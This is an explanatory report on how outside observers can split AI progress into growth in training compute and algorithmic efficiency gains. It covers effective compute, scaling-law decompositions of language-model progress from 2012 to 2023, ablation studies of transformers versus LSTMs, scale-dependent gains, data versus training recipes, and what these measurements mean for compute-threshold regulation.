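# Telling hardware from algorithms: how outsiders can measure what drives AI progress

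## Effective compute and the two questions of attribution

AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power and find methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Researchers call the attempt to separate these two sources attribution, or decomposition. In an early example from 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best such system of 2012, had come to take 44 times less computation. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, recounts that result. Similar estimates for language models now inform forecasts of AI progress and debates about how to regulate it. These estimates are still rough, partly because outsiders can count chips and data centres far more easily than they can see a company's methods.

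### What training compute consists of

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP that its developer spends on the training run that produces it. Four quantities multiply together to give that number:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. For example, a hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who lacks these figures can instead estimate the total, C, from the model and its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation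 C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each component of training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the running time 1.53×, while total training compute grew 4.17×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for roughly 40% of the growth, faster chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%. Utilisation seems to have grown about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left it out of these shares.

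"Hardware" is therefore a loose name for the compute side, since faster chips are a technical advance but having more chips is mostly a matter of money. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010, about 4.4× a year, to higher spending. Spending is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover every use of the machines, not just training. There is less room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

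The cost of training doesn't separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this cost falls both when a dollar buys more computation and when better algorithms need less of it.

### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Attribution also needs a measure of how good a model is. Pretraining loss is the measure with the longest record. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

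*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word after the first three. The model's overall loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a test text the model has not seen before. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, one in two gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.39 has a perplexity of 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

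Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula for that regularity. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L₀ is a floor, the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the error from limited model size and limited data. Both shrink as the model and dataset grow, but with diminishing returns. If α were one third, each halving of the middle term would take eight times as many parameters. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer who divides each compute budget sensibly between N and D gets a single curve of loss against training compute. A researcher can use this curve to convert an improvement in loss into an amount of compute.

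Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. That stage can greatly affect capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because different datasets and ways of cutting text into tokens give different scores, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes.

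Benchmarks fill some of the gap. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as of September 2026. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses the index to estimate how much improvement loss doesn't capture. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, ECI at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as ECI at the frontier of that group. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the largest companies' closed models.

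Neither measure separates compute from methods by itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 to calculate that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Either bigger training runs or better methods would make loss fall faster. After seeing the chart, Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis.

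### Effective compute

With compute along the bottom and capability up the side, an older method traces one curve and a newer method traces another, further to the left. The horizontal distance between them is the efficiency gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level and the new one needs 10²⁵, the gain is 3. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the usual definition of effective compute as this gain times training compute:

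E = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain over a fixed older method. E is the compute that the older method would have needed to get the same result. E is defined only relative to that method, so two studies that choose different older methods can report different values of E for the same model.

Suppose C grows 4× in a year, close to the long-run trend, and A grows 3×, which is about what Ho and colleagues found for pretraining up to 2023. Effective compute grows 12×. How much of that came from each? Ordinary subtraction gives a poor answer. Starting from 1, compute alone would have raised E to 4, a gain of 3, and algorithms alone would have raised it to 3, a gain of 2. The actual gain is 11, so 6 units belong to neither. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and remove the leftover:

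ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48 = 1.39 + 1.10 (rounded)

On a log scale, compute accounts for 1.39 of the total 2.48, or 56%, and algorithms account for the remaining 44%. Logarithms also suit the subject because, on a scaling curve, multiplying compute by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed amount, raises capability by a roughly similar amount each time.

The percentages look firmer than they are. Anson Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency grows about 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2× to 50×. Holding compute growth at 4×, that interval moves the algorithmic share from a third to almost three quarters:

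| Yearly growth in A | Yearly growth in E | Share from compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 67% | 33% |
| 3× | 12× | 56% | 44% |
| 10× | 40× | 38% | 62% |
| 50× | 200× | 26% | 74% |

"Algorithms" is also a broad label, since by convention A covers anything that lowers the training compute needed, including better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12.0× gain in efficiency and better recipes for 3.7×. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the scale of commercial models, so the ratio may not hold for those models.

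Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a use of data that distorts the accounting. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but only because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. This kind of gain also doesn't multiply compute at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

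### When efficiency depends on scale

The logarithmic split assumes that A is the same for training runs of every size. Many improvements break that assumption because their benefit grows with training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might give a 1.1× gain over a conventional network at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4× gain at 10²⁵.

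If a developer moves from a conventional network at 10²⁰ FLOP to a mixture of experts at 10²⁵, effective compute rises 400,000-fold, but the share credited to the new design depends on the order of the changes. If the developer changes the design first and then scales up, the design contributes a factor of 1.1, or less than 1% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the scaling comes first, the design contributes a factor of 4, or about 11%. The start and end points are the same in both cases. Averaging the two orders gives 6%, but that number is a convention, and more data about the two models would not make it more accurate.

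In terms of growth rates, the trouble is an extra term:

growth of E = growth of A at fixed C + growth of C + (growth of C × s)

where s is the percentage by which A rises when C rises by 1%. When s is zero, the last term vanishes and the simple split works. When s is positive, the last term needs both the invention and the scaling, and neither has a better claim to it.

How much this matters depends on how common such improvements are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain it measures to a single such improvement, the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that language models now use. Economic models mostly don't account for the problem. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, lists among its limitations that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension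 and misses how gains vary with scale.

### What produced the algorithms

Even if the split did hold, and 44% of a year's growth in effective compute came from algorithms, there would be a separate question of attribution about what produced those algorithms. People often confuse this question with the one about capability. The possible sources are human labour, AI labour and R&D compute, which is all the computation a developer uses to make better models, including experiments that never lead to a product.

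Experiments matter because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and often the only way to find out is to run a trial that uses a lot of compute. Compute therefore contributes to capability both directly, as C, and as one of the causes of A. If efficiency growth doubled at two companies in the same year, one might have tripled its budget for experiments, while the other kept its budget flat and handed much of its research to AI agents. A decomposition of capability would give the same result for both, though the first company's pace depends on buying more chips and the second's may depend on how good its own models have become. The second company also needs chips to run its agents, so the two cases are not entirely distinct.

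Economists and forecasters usually approach the matter with a ratio, which Davidson writes as r. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, r is 1. In many models, AI systems doing the research could speed up their own improvement without new hardware if r is above 1, but the speed-up fades if r is below 1. Anson Ho reports that published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Errors in the capability split also affect this ratio. If part of the measured growth in A came only from scaling up an old invention, the estimate of r will be too high for a period when compute isn't growing.

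Evidence about AI labour, by contrast, tends to be about people's output. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in *Notes*, a series from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this figure implies an uplift of more than 2×, where uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise an individual researcher's output. That doesn't imply that algorithms improve twice as fast, because researchers who write code faster may just spend longer waiting for chips to run their experiments.

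### Why governments care

Some laws on advanced AI apply only above a set amount of training compute, so they don't account for gains in A. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI counts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to cross that level, and expects about 30 models to have crossed it by the start of 2027 if the trend continues. A developer that trains at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP every year stays below the threshold, but if A triples each year, the developer's effective compute still rises 27-fold in three years. The real increase could be smaller, since some of the usual gains appear only when runs get bigger, and outsiders would especially like to know how much smaller.

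A METR staff member, speaking personally in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development appears to come from compute efficiency and not from the absolute amount of compute. If that is right, the cause of the efficiency gains also matters for policy. Limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs if that progress depends on large experiments. But if AI labour can find big gains from small experiments, counting chips would give little warning of them.

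## The statistical decomposition of language models from 2012 to 2023

In March 2024 Ho and colleagues published the first large decomposition of progress in language models. They collected results for models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and its date. The date stands in for algorithms. If two models have the same size and amount of data but the later one has a lower loss, they attribute the difference to better methods. Their main result is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

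### Origins in image recognition

The method came from work on image classifiers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy would have been nearly the same, but the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so a hard target makes algorithms look more important.

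Erdil and Besiroglu therefore dropped the single target. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image models and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that required compute halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement, depending on which two classifiers they compared. They assumed a constant pace because they had too few models per year to estimate how it varied, and warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant. Ho and colleagues adopted both the design and this assumption.

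### Adding the year to a scaling law

The language data came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models that the team tested itself. Each score measures how well a model predicts text from WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The equation requires a model's loss, publication date, parameter count and dataset size, and 231 of the more than 400 models had all four. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper so that a few papers don't dominate.

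The starting point is the scaling law from the previous section, L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β. Ho and colleagues replaced the actual parameters N and data D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially over time:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. Putting these into the scaling law gives

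L = L₀ + (a/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (b/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. In the main version the team set the floor L₀ to zero, because their data could not pin it down, and let a and b differ between the three test sets.

Getting a halving time from the fitted numbers takes two steps. First, dividing each year term by its exponent recovers the growth rates: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. Then, because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

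halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

In the version that Ho and colleagues presented later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038, so g_D is 1.27. In the same version, α = 0.083 and α_year = −0.001, so g_N is about −0.01. They sum to 1.25, and dividing 0.693 by 1.25 gives 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The paper's own figure for this equation is 6.1 months, the median after refitting it to many random resamples of the data.

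By these estimates, nearly all the progress came from getting more out of each token of data, and almost none from getting more out of each parameter. That split deserves little weight because α_year tends to fall when β_year rises across the resamples, so the total is estimated much more precisely than its two parts.

### Why the interval widened

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some let progress act only on parameters or only on data, and others gave each test set its own rate. The team scored each version by how well it predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. Many did about equally well but implied different halving times. The preprint of March 2024 and the NeurIPS version handle this disagreement differently:

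| Version | Equations used | Median halving time (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 | – | 4.5–14.3 |
| Preprint | Ten best-scoring | 7.8 | – | 1.5–17.6 |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| NeurIPS | Best version of each type | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 0.9–24.6 |

Epoch AI's summary post gives an interval of 5 to 14 months. This comes from the first row, which assumes the preferred equation is right and covers the uncertainty from limited data. The NeurIPS abstract by Ho and colleagues gives about 2 to 22 months, from the last row, which adds uncertainty about which equation to use. The ten best-scoring entries in the preprint could include the same type of equation several times with different fitting settings. For NeurIPS, the team took one entry from each type, so equations whose results differed from the rest counted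 for more. They also rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred equation's median by more than two months but hardly changed the top of its interval.

The abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, while the post gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At 95%, the abstract's interval would be even wider. The gap is also larger in yearly terms, since the abstract's interval implies that efficiency grows between 1.5× and 64× a year and the post's implies between 1.8× and 5.3×. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the fastest rates. The slow end is more believable, and even there efficiency grows by about half every year.

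Even the wider interval depends on how the team counted data. The main analysis counts each token in the dataset once, however many times the model reads it. When the team counted every reading, the median halving time dropped to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single reading wherever a paper didn't report the number, the 95% interval ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months, and a negative halving time would mean that algorithms had got worse. There are good reasons to reject those versions, since some models were trained for hundreds of passes over the same text and later passes teach a model much less. A version that allowed for these diminishing returns, and still assumed a single reading where the number was missing, gave 5.8 months.

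### Two ways of dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues divided progress between compute and algorithms in two ways. The simpler one applies the halving time to the whole of 2014–2023, which gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold over that period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues report a share slightly under two-thirds, and one of their charts shows compute growing 17 million-fold, which would make the share 62%.

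The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding an average rate over nine years. The team points out that no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

The second way uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory. It calculates how much the predicted perplexity falls as each factor in turn changes from its value in an older model to its value in a newer one. It then averages each factor's effect over every possible order of the changes, as in the mixture-of-experts example in the previous section. By this measure, bigger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. For example, algorithms account for 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 5% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, released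 a year later.

These percentages describe individual pairs of models less well than they seem to. The move from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer was one of the biggest design changes of the period, yet the algorithmic share for that pair is only 18%. The main equation has no term for a model's design, so it assigns the same average progress to any two models released two years apart, whatever their developers changed. When the team added a term for the transformer, they estimated that the design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

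The algorithmic share also shrank over time. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithms improved more slowly after about 2018, so they think the share most likely fell because spending on compute began to rise sharply around then. Someone who tracked only the share could mistake that rise in spending for a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

### Compute and the calendar

Later models usually had both more compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations, and it is the most basic problem with the method. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every developer uses 2.7 times as much data each year and that the part of the loss due to limited data falls by 8% a year. One explanation is that β and β_year are both 0.04, in which case data efficiency grows 2.7× a year. Another is that β is 0.07 and β_year is 0.01, in which case data efficiency grows only 1.15×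 a year. Both explanations fit perfectly, and adding models that followed the same pattern would not help to choose between them.

The fit can separate the effect of scale from the effect of time because small and large models came out in the same years. But *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers do not choose the size of their models at random. A company with excellent algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one. Large datasets would then tend to go with weaker algorithms, and the fit would understate the effect of data and overstate the effect of time. If the best-run companies instead have both the best algorithms and the most data, the error goes the other way.

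Whitfill simulated the problem using the actual dataset sizes and dates. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much algorithms vary between developers in the same year, which nobody has measured.

Some evidence suggests that the preprint overstates progress. Controlled experiments, which hold algorithms fixed, put β at about 0.37, whereas the preprint's estimate is 0.04. Progress is β_year divided by β, so a β that is too small inflates it, by a factor of about nine in Whitfill's first-pass estimate. That is probably too high. The experiments measure the effect of data on the part of the loss above the floor L₀, while Ho and colleagues set L₀ to zero and measured the effect on the whole loss. This makes both β and β_year smaller,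 so their ratio changes little. Ho and colleagues also fit a version with a floor, but the floor for WikiText-103 came out at zero, so that check is not very informative.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get around the problem by using benchmark scores. They estimated the effect of compute from families of models trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that algorithms did not vary within a family. Their estimated rates of algorithmic progress were higher than the 2024 paper's, but broadly consistent with them. This counts against a ninefold overstatement, but benchmarks also reflect improvements that loss does not, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

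The year terms also absorb anything else that changed over the period, including better data and some changes in how researchers ran the tests. In Ho and colleagues' main estimates, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered it by about 30% in one otherwise unchanged LSTM. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes were too small in an average year to explain the trend. An analysis restricted to models trained on the benchmarks' own training text gave a similar halving time of 5.7 months.

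### One rate for every scale, and no post-training

In Ho and colleagues' main equation, a year of algorithmic progress saves the same fraction of compute for a small model as for a huge one. Their appendix has a counterexample in Chinchilla scaling, the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

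They looked for this kind of effect across the whole dataset by letting the exponents α and β change over time. An equation that allowed progress only through the exponents predicted about as badly as one with no progress at all, so they left the effect out. But around 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while the largest training runs were already near 10²⁵, so the data contain little information about the range where differences in scaling would matter most.

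*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, concludes that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of models getting bigger. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made their models bigger, the method could still record algorithmic progress after 2018. A transformer advantage ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale would appear as a further tenfold algorithmic gain, or about 1.4× a year. If the essay is right, much of the measured progress would have stopped if training runs had stopped growing.

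Ho and colleagues also left out post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, so their estimate doesn't include better fine-tuning, search methods, or prompts that get a model to reason step by step. Their data end in 2023, before reasoning models made post-training much more important.

### What a monitor could have used

A government writing rules in 2024 could see that a legal compute threshold would need regular review, even if progress was at the slow end of the interval. If required compute halves every 22 months, after three years a developer can match the pretraining performance of a model at the threshold with about a third of the compute. If it halves every eight months, the developer needs less than a twentieth.

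The estimate was much less suited to detecting a software-led acceleration, meaning a rise in the pace of progress that growth in training compute doesn't explain. The equation uses one rate of algorithmic progress for the whole period. If algorithmic progress had been twice as fast in the last of the eleven years, the average rate would have risen by about 9%, shortening an eight-month halving time to 7.3 months. The estimate's interval of 2 to 22 months is far too wide to reveal that change. Ho and colleagues also tested for a single change of pace, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the break. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and they caution that the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

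Adding newer models would have been difficult because the method requires each model's size and amount of training data. For GPT-4, released in 2023, Ho and colleagues could cite only a rumour about its design and an outside report on how many times it was trained on the same data.

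## Retraining old and new methods side by side

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to train models with the old method and the new one on the same data and compare how much computation each needs. This avoids treating a model's release date as a stand-in for its algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to learn which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They could find less than a hundredfold gain in small models. They concluded that most of the rest comes from old inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

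### Small gains in small models

The experiments started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The team replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That was the lowest loss every version could reach.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
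|---|---|
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters): SGD to AdamW | 1.87× |
| Normalisation (rescaling of signals inside the network): after each layer's main step to before it | 1.87× |
| Encoding of word order: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input): GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes over the run) | under 1.05× |

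Papers that introduce such changes tend to report larger gains than these experiments found, and larger gains than later papers that compare several methods.

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Based on multiplying the separate gains, the modern transformer should have been 3.43 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Between an LSTM and the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 16.66× and the measured gain was 6.28×. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Multiplying together a laboratory's list of improvements will therefore probably overestimate the total gain.

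### Two curves with different slopes

The LSTM fell further behind when the team set a harder target. At a loss of 5.3 it needed about six times as much compute as the transformer, and at 4.4 it needed 26 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute C:

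LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The 1.9 is the floor L₀. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Let G be its efficiency gain, which means that an LSTM needs G × C to match a transformer trained with C. At equal loss,

39.7/(G × C)^0.067 = 86.2/C^0.093

Solving for G shows that it grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger, even if nobody changes the design. The exponent 0.39 is s in the growth formula from the first section.

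The fitted curve for the retro transformer has an exponent of 0.089, so it runs almost parallel to the modern one. Here is the same modern transformer measured against both older designs, calculated from the published curves:

| Compute used by the modern transformer (FLOP) | Gain over LSTM | Gain over retro transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6× | 1.0× |
| 10¹⁷ | 37× | 1.2× |
| 10²⁰ | 540× | 1.6× |
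| 10²³ | 8,000× | 2.2× |

Only the top of the table is near the range of the experiments. The numbers further down are very rough, and rounding in the published exponents alone can change the 8,000 by more than a factor of two. The curves also slightly miss some of the direct measurements, such as the 1.33× for the retro transformer.

The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction. Under the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, parameters grow with compute (C) as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, so most of any extra compute goes into a bigger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from published formulas, without training any models. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7× at 10²³, compared with the 1.6× that Ho and colleagues calculated for PaLM.

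Extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the individual gains multiply to 21,400× over an LSTM. The switch to a transformer accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×, which together make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other changes the team counted multiply to about 2.5×, including 2× for mixture of experts, a figure taken from other papers. For 2023, when training runs were smaller, the total is 6,930×, within a factor of about three of the 22,000× the team set out to explain.

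The team took its 2025 figure of 2 × 10²³ from a trend line through notable models. The largest training runs that year used hundreds of times more compute, so reaching them would require extrapolating the curves even further.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The close match to 22,000× may be partly luck. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the paper is "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The team's own sensitivity analysis supports his criticism. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 2023 total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. That analysis uses a central value of 3,360×, about half of the 6,930× in the team's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In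 all these scenarios, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the gain.

A fair comparison also requires the old method to be tuned well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published advice on how to scale up an LSTM. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, reduced the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers long believed that the optimiser SGD was far worse than Adam for transformers, until others found settings that closed much of the gap. If someone found similarly good settings for large LSTMs, part of the transformer's advantage would disappear. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which are old and fairly cheap, so a group with more money could test much of this.

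Anson Ho, writing in February 2026, mostly accepts the argument about scale anyway. He doubts that it explains everything, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause of that improvement.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose a developer trains a modern transformer with mixture of experts every year, increasing compute at the usual rate without changing the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. They would show a constant 2× advantage, and so no improvement, when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct, because when a gain depends on scale, the baseline determines both its size and how fast it appears to grow. Steady exponential progress against an old baseline therefore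 does not guarantee any improvement over the methods in use now.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how much efficiency improves if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is then 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even the slower rate overstates what recent research contributed, since nearly all of the 155× comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

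Forethought also suspects that the original paper understates the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the 2× gain from mixture of experts as fixed, but two later papers found that the gain grows with compute. One estimated 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain, but if either is roughly right, the developer in the example would show some progress even against an ordinary transformer, still without any new ideas.

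### Crossing recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset, so their experiments could not measure the benefits of better data. In a September 2026 study, Patel and Han also varied the data, combining seven yearly recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven yearly datasets. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han tried all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and some of them with other amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

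They compared these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing them by loss would have been unfair. A model trained on news articles predicts news articles well, so the choice of test text would largely determine which dataset did best. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and the 49-way comparison had only one run per combination.

Results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that the Pile's technical and legal material may not help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Different datasets would probably do better on programming tests and lead to a different figure for progress in data.

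The 12.0× gain from data is 1.51× a year, and the 3.7× gain from recipes is 1.24× a year. Multiplied together, they would give 44×. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, efficiency grew 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. The two gains must therefore partly overlap, as in the ablations, or depend on where in the grid one measures them. Patel and Han see little interaction, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, that finding is about scores at one budget, and a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is decent evidence that data mattered more in these small models, but the two figures aren't shares of a known total.

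Larger models could change both numbers. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, whereas mediocre text does a large model little harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in a middle range of compute, 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

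The figure for recipes could be higher for larger models. Many changes to model design since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs from failing, and a model small enough to train without trouble gains nothing from them. Patel and Han make this point themselves, and add that much of the value of model research has been to make larger amounts of compute usable. Data could therefore contribute a much smaller share at the frontier than in these experiments. But they did not test synthetic data or text that experts write for AI companies, both of which might matter more for the best models.

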